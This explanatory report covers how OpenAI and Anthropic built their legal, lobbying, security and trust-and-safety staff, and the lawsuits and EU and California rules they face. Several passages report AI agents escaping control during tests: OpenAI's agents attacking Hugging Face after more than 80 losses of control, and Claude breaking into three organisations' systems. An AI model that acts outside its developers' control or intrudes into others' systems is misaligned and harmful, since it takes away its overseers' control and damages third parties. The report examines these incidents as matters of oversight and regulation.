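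California's lawsuit of November 16 is different because it says OpenAI endangered people whether or not they used ChatGPT. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and of unfair competition. It argues that the attack on Hugging Face was foreseeable because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising strict controls, and that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

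The state wants civil penalties and a court order that would make OpenAI change its practices. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab has identified, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026). This objection has some merit, since Claude broke into three organisations during Anthropic's tests. But OpenAI's staff had seen an alert in June and let the test continue, which weakens its defence. The lawsuit is a few weeks old, and the court has not yet tested any of these claims.

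### Selling shares

Anthropic strengthened its legal leadership before filing its S-1. Investors can sue a company if that document leaves out or misstates something important. In August 2025 Anthropic hired Jeffrey Bleich, a former diplomat and litigator, as general counsel under its chief legal officer, Brian Israel (Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Taps New General Counsel Amid AI Firm’s Funding Push* (2025)). Elena Leichty, who had worked at Anthropic since 2023, later replaced Bleich. The S-1's cover lists Israel, Leichty, two of their colleagues and ten lawyers from two outside firms.

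The deadlines are hard for a young finance department to meet. Anthropic filed its S-1 only 26 days after the third quarter ended, without full accounts for that quarter, and some critics therefore suspected it of hiding the results. Mowshowitz thought it more likely that the company could not yet prepare accounts to the required standard so quickly.

Since its shares began trading in November, Anthropic has had to report its results every quarter and disclose important events promptly. Once it decides that a security breach matters to investors, it generally has four business days to disclose it. If somebody repeated the Cathedral intrusion now, the lawyers would have to make that judgment while the security team was still working out what the intruders had taken.

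Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, its directors have a legal defense if a shareholder complains about spending on safety, though the law does not specify how much they should spend.

### What the European and Californian laws require

The EU's AI Act and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) require developers to document their safety practices. The EU requirements began in August 2025, and SB 53 took effect in January 2026. SB 53's heaviest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

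| | EU AI Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Write | Technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data | A public framework for managing catastrophic risk, reviewed every year |
| Test | Evaluate the most advanced models, including by attacking them, and reduce the risks found | Carry out the risk assessments promised in the framework |
| Report | Tell the Commission about new advanced models and serious incidents | Publish a risk summary with each new model; report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days |
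| Largest fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

The European rules are more specific about risks than California's SB 53. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists large-scale dangers such as chemical and biological incidents, loss of control, hacking and harmful manipulation. Most of the companies concerned, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have signed a voluntary code of practice that sets out how to comply. SB 53 mostly lets developers write their own rules and penalizes them for breaking those rules. It also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

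SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident if it causes death or injury, but the agents in the Hugging Face attack harmed only computers. This gap may be one reason California's complaint relies on older laws about nuisance and unfair competition.

For the first year of the AI Act's obligations, the European Commission could only talk to companies about their compliance. Since August 2, 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand information and access to models, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model, according to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. It can also fine a company just for refusing to provide information, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The office sent its first formal requests on August 24. Mätzler wrote in *Takeaways for GPAI providers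 from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office expected companies to have their documents ready by then.

OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the office some documents after their agents' break-ins, but the office found them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests (Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use models.

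No legal department could answer those questions alone. Security engineers know whether a test environment is sealed, researchers know what outside evaluators have tested, and the safeguards team knows what it monitors. Lawyers interpret the questions, collect the answers and check that they match what the company has told its investors and the state of California.

In early December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission said only that it was "currently assessing" their replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The companies may have a good defence, because the AI Act exempts research and both sets of break-ins happened during testing. But people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could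 still count as a failure to assess risk. If the exemption applies, the Act will not cover some of the most dangerous work a lab does, such as testing a model's hacking ability with its safeguards switched off.

### How legal duties affect safety research

The duty to report risks is the best example of a legal requirement that gives companies a reason to fund safety work. A large developer that releases a new frontier model in California must publish a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks, so it needs people to design the tests, run them and interpret the results. A manager who wanted to cut that team to save money would have to show the company's lawyers how it could still release its next model legally.

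The text of the law is strong evidence that companies have to do this work, but there is only weak evidence that it increased their research budgets. Both companies were already testing for dangerous capabilities and publishing the results before either law applied. The European Commission says it holds compliance talks to improve how companies manage risk, but it has an interest in saying so and gives no example of a team that grew. The laws also put more emphasis on testing finished models than on basic research into how models work. Their clearest benefit is probably that they make existing work harder to cut when money is short.

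By contrast, document production, the work of finding and handing over evidence, needs engineers as well as lawyers when done on a large scale. In the Times case, a judge ordered OpenAI in November 2025 to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. Earlier that year the court had made OpenAI keep chats that users had deleted, so the litigators' duty to preserve evidence conflicted with the privacy lawyers' promise to erase them. These orders are good evidence that the case took up engineers' time, but not that it took up safety researchers' time, since data engineers could have done most of the work.

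The investigations of the break-ins are more likely to take up safety researchers' time, because the people who understand how the agents escaped are also trying to prevent it from happening again. Yet California complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public material, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. If that is true, the response can't have taken the researchers very long. A court order to produce everything about the 80 incidents would take far more of their time.

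Legal risk can also limit what staff publish. In its complaint, California uses OpenAI's past assurances about its safeguards against the company, and quotes a warning from current and former employees that AI could soon escape human control. A cautious lawyer who read the complaint would want to check the next safety paper before publication, and might remove its most useful paragraph. This worry is reasonable, but so far it is based on lawyers' incentives, not on a documented case of a blocked paper. SB 53 offers some protection by forbidding developers to stop certain employees from reporting catastrophic dangers to the authorities, but it does not give those employees a right to publish their research.

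## Government affairs and lobbying

Government affairs staff at the two companies try to influence future laws, while lawyers help the companies comply with existing ones like SB 53. In 2019 OpenAI's policy employees were mainly researchers. They studied questions such as how to release GPT-2, an early language model, in stages so that outsiders could look for misuse. OpenAI did not lobby the federal government until 2023, according to Axios' *2024 tech lobbying in review* (2025). Anthropic began lobbying in March 2023, the month it started selling access to Claude, according to Legis1, which tracks lobbying disclosures.

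### Four kinds of policy work

Policy researchers write papers and proposals, while lobbyists take the company's position to legislators and officials, usually on a particular bill, budget or contract. Public campaigns try to persuade voters, for instance through advertising or a ballot measure, and election spending supports or opposes particular candidates. A company can use all four to promote one idea. Its researchers might propose that the government test new models, its lobbyists might bring the proposal to Congress, and a group it funds might buy advertisements for candidates who would vote for it.

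Outsiders can see some of this work much better than the rest. American law requires companies to report their federal lobbying every quarter, but not to publish what they spend on policy papers. Some nonprofits can spend money on politics without naming their donors.

Anthropic started filing its own quarterly lobbying reports in early 2024, after hiring its first in-house lobbyist, Rachel Appleton. In its federal disclosure for the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic (2026) named seven lobbyists, three of them for the first time, and reported contacts with the House, the Senate and the White House. The Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* reports that Anthropic has also hired outside firms with ties to each party. Such firms provide relationships that a new company cannot build quickly. Republican lobbyists founded two of the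 firms, Acquia Group and Continental Strategy. A third, Avenue Solutions, advertises relationships with Democratic members of Congress built over three decades.

Both companies are also opening Washington offices, according to AI Directory's summary of a New York Times report. The same executive may deal with several governments. Ann O'Leary, who wrote to the Canadian government after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, had signed a California campaign filing for OpenAI a month earlier. The filing lists OpenAI as a sponsor of a committee called the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition (OpenAI, 2026). Because this was a public campaign, OpenAI's contributions to it would not appear in the company's federal lobbying reports.

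### Federal lobbying

OpenAI spent more than twice as much as Anthropic on federal lobbying in 2024, but Anthropic has since overtaken it.

| Period | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $260,000 | $280,000 |
| 2024 | $1.76 million | $720,000 |
| 2025 | nearly $3 million | $3.13 million |
| January–March 2026 | $1.02 million | $1.56 million |
| April–June 2026 | $1.2 million | $1.97 million |

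The figures for 2023 and 2024 come from Tech Edition (2025), though the Washington Examiner puts Anthropic's 2023 spending at only $210,000. Anthropic's later figures, up to March 2026, come from LegiList, a site that compiles the official reports. OpenAI's total for 2025 is from *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, and its figure for early 2026 is from the Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group critical of the company. Issue One, which campaigns to reduce the influence of money in politics, reported both companies' spending for the second quarter.

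Anthropic therefore spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. But both companies still lobby on a small scale compared with large technology firms. Meta spent $26.29 million in 2025, more than any other company in any industry and about eight times as much as Anthropic. The gap had narrowed by the second quarter of 2026, when Meta spent nearly $6 million, about three times Anthropic's figure and five times OpenAI's. Meta also has far more lobbyists. Fortune (2026) reported that it had 86 in the first quarter and that Alphabet, Google's parent company, had 88.

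Spending rose again in the third quarter. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the government watchdog POGO, found that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 23% more than in the second quarter. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reported that Meta spent $5.9 million. POGO seems to count more spending than the companies themselves report. Its growth rate implies that the three spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter, but their own reports for that quarter add up to about $4.4 million. POGO may be adding the separate reports of outside lobbying firms, which could count some of the money twice.

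The reports do not divide spending by subject, so these totals do not measure how hard a company lobbied for or against safety rules. Anthropic's list of subjects for the first quarter of 2026 includes AI legislation and chip export controls, but also permits for energy projects, AI in health care, a children's online safety bill, and the budgets of the Census Bureau and the Food and Drug Administration. The Pentagon's procurement rules and supply chain designations are on the list too. Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon over its two prohibitions that quarter, so it probably spent some of what was then its largest lobbying total on defending its own position as a supplier.

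By the second quarter, Anthropic was concentrating its lobbying on export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Congress had many AI bills for both companies to lobby on. POGO cites a count of at least 99, about half of them meant to reduce AI's harms.

### Election spending

The sums in election campaigns are far larger. Much of the money goes through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they do not coordinate with the candidates they support. The best-funded AI super PAC, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and one set of national rules instead of separate state laws. The Next Web (2026) lists its main funders as Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of the venture capital firm a16z, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Axios'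 *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that Leading the Future and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million by April 2026.

Greg Brockman's donations to Leading the Future are his own money, although headlines often describe the group as backed by OpenAI. This distinction offers limited reassurance because he helps run OpenAI and shares its interests. He and his wife also gave $25 million to a PAC that supports President Trump.

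Anthropic, by contrast, has used company money. In February 2026 it pledged $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that supports candidates who favour AI safety rules. Leading the Future was then planning to spend $125 million that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). Earle (2026) reported in the New York Post article *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* that Anthropic gave another $20 million in late July, bringing its total to $40 million. That is about five times what Anthropic reported spending on federal lobbying from 2023 to June 2026.

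| Donor | Recipient | Amount | Whose money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Public First Action | $40 million | The company's |
| Andreessen, Horowitz, Brockman and others | Leading the Future and affiliates | More than $140 million by April 2026 | Investors' and executives' |
| Brockman and his wife | A PAC supporting Trump | $25 million | Their own |
| Anthropic employees | AnthroPAC | Up to $5,000 each a year | Their own |
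| OpenAI employees | Alex Bores and groups backing him | Hundreds of thousands of dollars | Their own |

Public First Action is connected to three PACs, one for Republicans, one for Democrats and one for both. It had raised $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), so Anthropic had supplied about a quarter of its money by then. The Next Web notes that Anthropic restricted its contribution to policy education. The restriction probably matters little, because the group can use Anthropic's money for education and spend more of its other donations on elections.

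Anthropic set up AnthroPAC, a conventional company PAC, in April. It can give directly to candidates of both parties, but only from voluntary employee contributions, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026). If 1,000 employees each gave the maximum, it would collect $5 million a year, an eighth of what the company gave Public First Action.

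The two camps took opposite sides in a June Democratic primary for a New York City congressional seat. Alex Bores, a state assemblyman, had co-sponsored New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, which requires AI companies to report safety incidents and publish information about their safeguards. WYSU (2026) reported that AI and technology groups spent more than $29 million for and against him. Leading the Future attacked him, and Public First Action gave $3 million to a PAC that backed him. Bores lost to another assemblyman, Micah Lasher.

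The result does not show that the industry can defeat any candidate it dislikes, because both sides had a lot of money and voters had other reasons to choose between two Democrats from the same legislature. Axios' *AI+ Government* newsletter concluded in July 2026 that candidates were not clearly winning or losing on AI alone. But legislators considering a similar bill now know that sponsoring it could bring millions of dollars of hostile advertising, which may deter some of them.

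Many of OpenAI's staff disagreed with Brockman. In *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s*, Pho and Waldron (2026) found that the employees who donated most had supported Bores, while Anthropic's staff and executives were on the same side. An executive's donations are therefore poor evidence of what a company's employees think.

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) put total donations from AI companies, executives and investors at more than $180 million before the midterm elections. That total includes both Anthropic's donations and those of people who want the opposite policies. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Most of it is, but the $80 million raised by Public First Action is a large exception.

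### What each company asked for

*Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's main policy document of 2026, argues that publishing safety practices, which state laws already require, is no longer enough. It calls for the federal government to have the power to block or deter companies, including Anthropic, from releasing a model that poses a significant risk of catastrophe. Fines would depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise for repeated violations.

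The rules would apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (the basic calculations a computer performs), and only if the developer has more than $500 million in AI-related revenue or spends more than $1 billion on AI research and development. Anthropic names four dangers: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control over AI systems, and AI that speeds up AI research and so makes the other three worse.

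Developers covered by the rules would have to test their models, publish regular reports on their overall risks and hire at least one qualified outside evaluator to review them publicly. They would also have to protect their whole development environment against outsiders and employees. These duties, like those in SB 53, would create work for safety researchers. Anthropic admits that the plans for coping with a loss of control are less developed than those for biology and hacking. It suggests, for example, finding ways to detect and shut down AI systems that act outside their developers' control.

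Anthropic also says Congress should not override state laws unless it passes a federal law at least as strong as this proposal. Even then, it says, states should be free to regulate subjects the federal law does not cover, such as child safety.

OpenAI's 2026 blueprint, subtitled *Ideas to Keep People First*, puts more emphasis on the economy. It calls for sharing the wealth from advanced AI, reducing the risks of the transition and giving more people access to the technology, according to the Revolving Door Project. The group also quotes a critic who called the blueprint "a sophisticated exercise in corporate reputation management". That judgment is harsh, and the ideas could be good whatever OpenAI's motive. But OpenAI sells access to AI, so wider access is also in its commercial interest.

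OpenAI worked with the White House on an executive order, signed by Trump on June 2, 2026, that set up a voluntary framework. A company can leave such a framework when it becomes inconvenient, whereas Anthropic's proposal would let the government stop a release. The two companies also seem to have moved apart on chip exports. In October, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that OpenAI was dropping its support for export controls while Anthropic continued to support them.

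OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed most clearly over a 2025 proposal to stop states from regulating AI. Republicans put the ban in a budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. OpenAI and Google supported the ban, arguing that differing state laws would create legal uncertainty and slow innovation. Anthropic opposed it, arguing that it was too risky to wait for Congress to act. The Senate removed the ban from the bill in July 2025, and attempts to revive it have failed.

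OpenAI's complaint was reasonable, because a company that sells the same model in every state would find it much easier to follow one law than fifty. But the ban would have removed state rules without replacing them with federal ones, so it would have reduced uncertainty mainly by leaving developers with fewer obligations.

### Safety rules and self-interest

Anthropic's support for regulation can be read as an effort to make AI safer or to protect its business. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, took the second view in autumn 2025, accusing the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* (Carney, 2026) argues that the term is too generous, because the big companies created the rules themselves and so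 did not need to capture them. James Andrew Lewis, a former American diplomat, told the New York Post that companies benefit from regulation "because it hinders your competitors".

Anthropic's thresholds are a good test of this accusation. They would exempt a startup with $50 million in revenue and a small research budget, so the proposal would not directly freeze out new companies. It would bind Anthropic, and a company with one of the most capable models would be among the first to have a release blocked, so the proposal would be a foolish choice for a company that only wanted to hinder its rivals.

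A better version of the accusation is that the rules would be cheaper for Anthropic to follow than for a smaller competitor whose revenue was approaching $500 million. Anthropic already has security staff, lawyers and people who test models for dangerous abilities, so it would mostly be doing what it does already, while the competitor would have to build all of this at once. The rules might still be worth having despite this advantage to Anthropic.

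Anthropic's support for SB 53, California's transparency law, is stronger evidence that it wants safety rules. Dario Amodei says the company played a key role in passing the law when doing so was "politically perilous", and that it had argued for a stronger version. Amodei wrote this to defend his company, but Sacks's attack supports his claim of political danger. Sacks blamed Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy", and a company that hoped to sell to the government had good reason to avoid a quarrel with the White House. Anthropic also warned investors of political backlash in its S-1, Axios reported in October 2026. The warning alone would prove little, because prospectuses list almost every possible risk, but Anthropic had already lost the Pentagon as a customer by then.

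In autumn 2026, a leak revealed that Anthropic had shared a draft bill on advanced AI with Congress. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, criticised it for overriding significant parts of state law, apparently including states' power to block dangerous releases. He also thought it would make it extremely difficult for the federal government to block a release. Mowshowitz, who has often praised Anthropic, described the draft as a variation on an existing bill, the Frontier Act, stronger in some places and weaker in others. He doubted that it was better than passing nothing, given how much state law it would override.

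If Calvin's description is accurate, the draft conflicts with what Anthropic had told the public. In its published framework, Anthropic asks for a real power to block dangerous models and says federal rules should override state ones only if the federal rules are strong. Anthropic wrote this draft itself, so it had made some of the concessions before anyone could demand them in a vote. Lobbyists do have to draft something that can pass, however, and a compromise with Congress would probably be weaker than the company's ideal.

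Calvin also pointed to Anthropic's letter to Congress about the incidents in which Claude broke into other organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic wrote that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals", a claim it later retreated from. Whether such behaviour is evidence of misaligned goals is a central question in frontier safety research, and a company's representatives should not settle it in the company's favour in a letter to legislators. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled both the letter and the draft bill better, but maintained that its costly decisions in favour of safety far outweighed the items on Calvin's list.

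He is probably right that some of Anthropic's positions have hurt the company. Its position on SB 53 and its opposition to the 2025 ban are hard to explain by self-interest alone. But its public positions also attract customers, employees and praise, so the private draft is especially important evidence of what Anthropic's lobbyists will accept when fewer people are watching.

OpenAI's positions mostly fit the view that lobbying protects the company. It supported a voluntary federal framework and the ban on state laws, both of which would leave it with fewer binding duties. The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Anthropic ramps up lobbying efforts as AI firms grapple with regulation* (2026) also reports that OpenAI opposed SB 53, though the outlet is minor and the article gives little detail. These positions don't prove bad faith, because someone who sincerely believed that state laws would slow useful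 research, or help China catch up, would have taken the same ones.

The child-safety campaign in California is a partial exception, because OpenAI sponsored it in a state where the company already faced lawsuits over harm to teenagers, when it could have stayed quiet and fought any new rules later. But sponsoring a campaign also gives a company a say in what the rules contain, and a parent who sees the name "Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition" would not guess that an AI company was behind it.

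## Where the staff came from

Both labs needed lobbyists, lawyers, investigators and security engineers faster than they could train them. The careers of the people in charge suggest that the labs hired only partly from the big technology companies, which have employed thousands of such specialists for years.

### The people in charge

| Function | Company | Person | Last employer | Earlier career | Joined |
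|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust and safety | OpenAI | Dave Willner (first head) | Airbnb | Facebook | February 2022 |
| Threat intelligence | OpenAI | Ben Nimmo (principal investigator) | Meta | Disinformation research | 2024 |
| Threat intelligence | Anthropic | Jacob Klein | Coinbase | Google | – |
| Security | OpenAI | Matt Knight (first head) | Agitator, a startup | – | 2020 |
| Security | OpenAI | Dane Stuckey | Palantir | – | October 2024 |
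| Security | Anthropic | Jason Clinton (first head) | Google | – | April 2023 |
| Security | Anthropic | Vitaly Gudanets | Netflix | Google | After May 2025 |
| Legal | OpenAI | Che Chang | Amazon | Law firms | 2021 |
| Legal | Anthropic | Brian Israel | ConsenSys Space | State Department | – |
| Legal | Anthropic | Jeffrey Bleich | Cruise | White House, law firms | August 2025 |
| Legal | Anthropic | Elena Leichty | Google | Law firm | July 2023 |
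| Government affairs | OpenAI | Chris Lehane | Haun Ventures | Airbnb, White House | 2024 |
| Government affairs | Anthropic | Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Carnegie Endowment | Courts, government, Stanford | August 2026 |

The table leaves out the heads of Anthropic's Safeguards team, Willner's successors, and Jason Kwon. Legal Dive reported that Chang replaced Kwon as OpenAI's general counsel when Kwon became chief strategy officer. Nimmo is OpenAI's best-known investigator but does not run a department. The entry for Leichty's earlier jobs relies on *Elena L*, a page on the organisation-chart site The Org that lists someone with her first name, title and starting year.

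Only four of the 13, Clinton, Leichty, Chang and Nimmo, came straight from "big technology", defined here as Google, Amazon, Meta, Apple and Microsoft. Seven came from other technology companies, Lehane from a venture capital firm and Cuéllar from a think tank. Three more had worked for the big companies earlier, Willner at Facebook and Klein and Gudanets at Google, which brings the total to seven. At least four had worked in government, all of them in legal work or government affairs. Chang and Leichty joined in more junior posts and rose to general counsel.

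None of the 13 had been an AI safety researcher, so the labs did not take these leaders away from safety research. The table cannot show whether researchers moved into less senior jobs in the new departments.

Anthropic hired two Google veterans for its security team. Clinton had led security for the infrastructure behind the Chrome browser and worked to defend it against "advanced persistent threats", the industry's term for patient, well-funded hackers who often work for governments, according to Databricks' *Jason Clinton*. Gudanets had spent over a decade at Google and nearly four years as CISO of Netflix, Hill reported in *Anthropic Expands Security Team With CISO Hire From Netflix*.

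OpenAI made Matt Knight its first security hire in 2020, when it was preparing to launch GPT-3 (Storyboard18's *OpenAI CISO Matt Knight steps down after over five years*). He had co-founded Agitator, a security research startup (Black Hat's *Matthew Knight*). OpenAI promoted him to CISO in September 2024 and a month later hired Dane Stuckey from Palantir, which sells data software to armies and intelligence agencies, to share the job (Bloomberg's *OpenAI Brings On Security Executive Dane Stuckey From Palantir* (2024)). Knight then took charge of security products (Fordham University's *Fireside Chat*) and resigned in January 2026.

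Anthropic's top lawyers have had more varied careers. Israel had been a State Department lawyer and then general counsel of Planetary Resources, a company that hoped to mine asteroids, according to The Org's *Brian Israel*. Stanford Law School's *Hon. Jeffrey Bleich* lists posts as special counsel to President Obama and chief legal officer of Cruise, a self-driving car company. Bleich became an international special envoy when Leichty replaced him as general counsel (Legal Business' *Anthropic names new general counsel as current GC steps into policy role*).

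Cuéllar is the most unusual hire. He had been a justice of California's Supreme Court, worked in three presidential administrations and co-led the state working group on frontier AI that reported before California passed SB 53. Anthropic notes that he had also been a trustee of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses most of the company's directors, since January 2026. *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy* (Dastin, 2026) reports that he resigned as a trustee to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, reporting to its president, Daniela Amodei. He is plainly qualified, but a trustee who might want a job at the company has a reason to be lenient with its managers. Requiring a gap of a year or two between the two posts would remove that reason.

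### Below the top

Many of the lawyers came from Google. Besides Leichty, Anthropic has two deputy general counsels from Google, Aparna Sridhar and a colleague who, according to the software trade association SIIA, led the team of lawyers advising Google Research on its products. OpenAI hired nearly two dozen lawyers over several months in about 2024, some for jobs outside the legal department. At least four came from Google, which Bloomberg Law called a frequent target of OpenAI's recruiters.

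Other departments hired from a wider range of employers. OpenAI's communications chief, Hannah Wong, joined from Apple in 2021. Its first chief compliance officer, Scott Schools, had held the same title at Uber (The Decoder's *OpenAI adds former government economist and compliance expert*). Its vice president of corporate security spent more than 20 years at the FBI and then worked in security at LinkedIn, Lending Club and Twitter, according to The Org's *Patrick G*. In November 2026, OpenAI hired Dan Driscoll, a former Secretary of the Army, to advise it on national security.

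In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s GC Chang Shares Insights from ‘Extremely Stressful’ Job* (2025), Chang described his department as a "melting pot" of people from big technology companies, startups, government, universities and law firms. He mostly hired senior people because nobody had much time to train juniors. He said many of them had liked their work at a large company but wanted to do it differently or for a different purpose. That explanation is flattering, and OpenAI's pay and shares presumably also attracted them.

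### What experience brought

Willner had experience writing rules for very large numbers of users. He started at Facebook in 2008 by helping people reset their passwords, then joined its first team of moderators and wrote its first systematic content policies, according to IST's *Dave Willner*. At Airbnb he built the team that set policy for users, and he oversaw quality and training for the trust staff.

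OpenAI stopped requiring advance approval of applications while Willner ran trust and safety. Social networks such as Facebook also let users post without prior approval. Willner may well have influenced the change, but OpenAI had so many applicants that it might have dropped the requirement anyway.

Klein's experience matches his current job more closely. At Google he designed the company's approach to countering violent extremism. He then built Coinbase's trust and safety organisation, which included threat investigators, data scientists, operations staff and policy writers. Cryptocurrency exchanges and Anthropic's investigators both have to find fraudsters who hide behind many accounts. His team at Anthropic also looks for new ways around the company's safeguards, according to RSA Conference's *Jacob Klein*.

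Renny Hwang, OpenAI's first litigator, is the clearest example of a hire who brought experience that a lawyer promoted from within a research lab could not have had. At Google he managed the company's copyright case against Oracle, working with the law firm Keker, Van Nest & Peters. Google won in the Supreme Court in 2021 on the ground of fair use. OpenAI relies on the same defence in its own copyright cases, and Keker is one of the three main firms representing it, as Bloomberg Law reported.

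Severity ratings, review queues and incident response procedures are harder to credit to anyone in particular, because they are standard across the industry and several of the new managers would have used them before.

Experienced managers also could not change everything. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story, cites five people who said staff had raised security concerns since before ChatGPT. OpenAI kept most of its code in one shared repository, so anyone with access could see details of projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI replied that it holds much of its most sensitive work elsewhere, under strict controls, and that the repository does not contain model weights. A new CISO can recommend splitting up such a repository, but the engineers who use it every day have to cooperate.

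### How small the early teams were

On July 21, 2023, Willner announced that he was leaving OpenAI after about a year and a half as head of trust and safety. He said he could not combine a "super intense job" with raising young children (The Decoder's *As AI safety concerns mount, OpenAI’s trust and safety head steps down*). Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, temporarily took over the team, and Willner agreed to advise until the end of the year, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's head of trust and safety steps down* (2023).

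ChatGPT was then eight months old and had tens of millions of users. Murati already had a demanding job running the company's technology, so OpenAI probably had no deputy ready to replace Willner. She can't have had much time for the team, though having a senior executive in charge may have given it more influence.

The FTC's demand for information arrived the same month. Chang, by then general counsel, said in Bloomberg Law's *‘Supercool’: OpenAI’s New Top Lawyer Preps to Face Novel Issues* (2023) that his team was still "relatively small" for the number of issues it faced. The communications team had just eight members around the time ChatGPT came out, according to Axios' *OpenAI names Hannah Wong as chief communications officer* (2024).

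The published figures for team sizes count different things.

| Team | Date | Size | Who is included |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security | 2020 | 1 | The first hire |
| OpenAI communications | About November 2022 | 8 | The whole team |
| OpenAI legal | October 2025 | About 90 | In-house lawyers |
| Anthropic legal | Early 2024 | A handful | In-house lawyers |
| Anthropic legal | June 2026 | About 12 | Lawyers under one deputy general counsel |
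| Anthropic security | May 2025 | 5.2% of employees | Security staff and "security-adjacent" roles |
| Anthropic government affairs | January–March 2026 | 7 | Lobbyists named in its federal report |

OpenAI's legal department grew the most visibly. When Chang joined in 2021, the whole company had just over 100 people, and by the end of 2025 his department alone had nearly that many.

Neither company seems to have published the size of its trust and safety or threat intelligence teams. This is the largest gap in the evidence, because these teams' work overlaps most with safety research. Any figures would be hard to compare, because the same person could count as security staff at OpenAI and safeguards staff at Anthropic. OpenAI's job advertisement *Technical Threat Investigator, Threat Intel Engineering* describes a threat intelligence team within Security that deals with both people who attack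 the company's systems and people who misuse its models. Anthropic's investigators work with Safeguards.

### Staff from within, and from the other lab

OpenAI has also moved its own engineers into security. In August 2026, a month after the break-in at Hugging Face, Thibault Sottiaux, who oversees product development, reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to improve its security infrastructure, according to one of AsiaOne's sources. OpenAI has not said how many engineers this involved or how long they will stay.

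This is the best-documented case of a new function taking staff from other work at OpenAI. The engineers came from production, so the most direct effect was probably slower product work. The move could also have hindered safety research if some of these engineers had maintained the systems that safety researchers use for experiments.

The labs also recruit from each other. OpenAI's head of preparedness, who deals with the risks of its most capable models, came from Anthropic, according to VOI's *OpenAI Hires Former Anthropic Employee as Head of Preparedness*. OpenAI had advertised the job at $555,000 a year plus shares. A hire like this strengthens one lab and weakens the other, whereas hiring a lawyer or security engineer from Google increases the number of people working on these problems at the two labs.

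Big technology companies have also supplied managers for this work. Irina Kofman joined OpenAI in 2024 after five years at Meta, where she had managed generative AI products, and first worked on safety and preparedness (Ding, in *OpenAI hires former Meta executive to lead strategic initiatives*). The two kinds of staff therefore overlap somewhat, at least among managers.

### Contract labellers

Outsourced workers did some of OpenAI's least pleasant work. In November 2021, OpenAI began sending passages of text to Sama, an outsourcing company with workers in Kenya, to get labelled examples for a classifier. Billy Perrigo described the arrangement in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, published in TIME in January 2023.

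About three dozen workers labelled descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. TIME reported that they took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour. Employees told the magazine they had to read 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift. Sama disputed this, saying the target was 70 passages and workers could earn up to $3.74 an hour after tax. The workers TIME interviewed said the material had scarred them mentally.

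OpenAI's three contracts with Sama were worth about $200,000 in total at $12.50 an hour, enough for 16,000 hours of work, or about eight people full-time for a year. At $2 an hour, the workers would have received $32,000 of the $200,000. Sama said the $12.50 also had to cover its other costs. The intelligence specialist's job that Anthropic advertised at $180,000 a year or more pays at least $90 an hour, about 45 times the Sama workers' $2.

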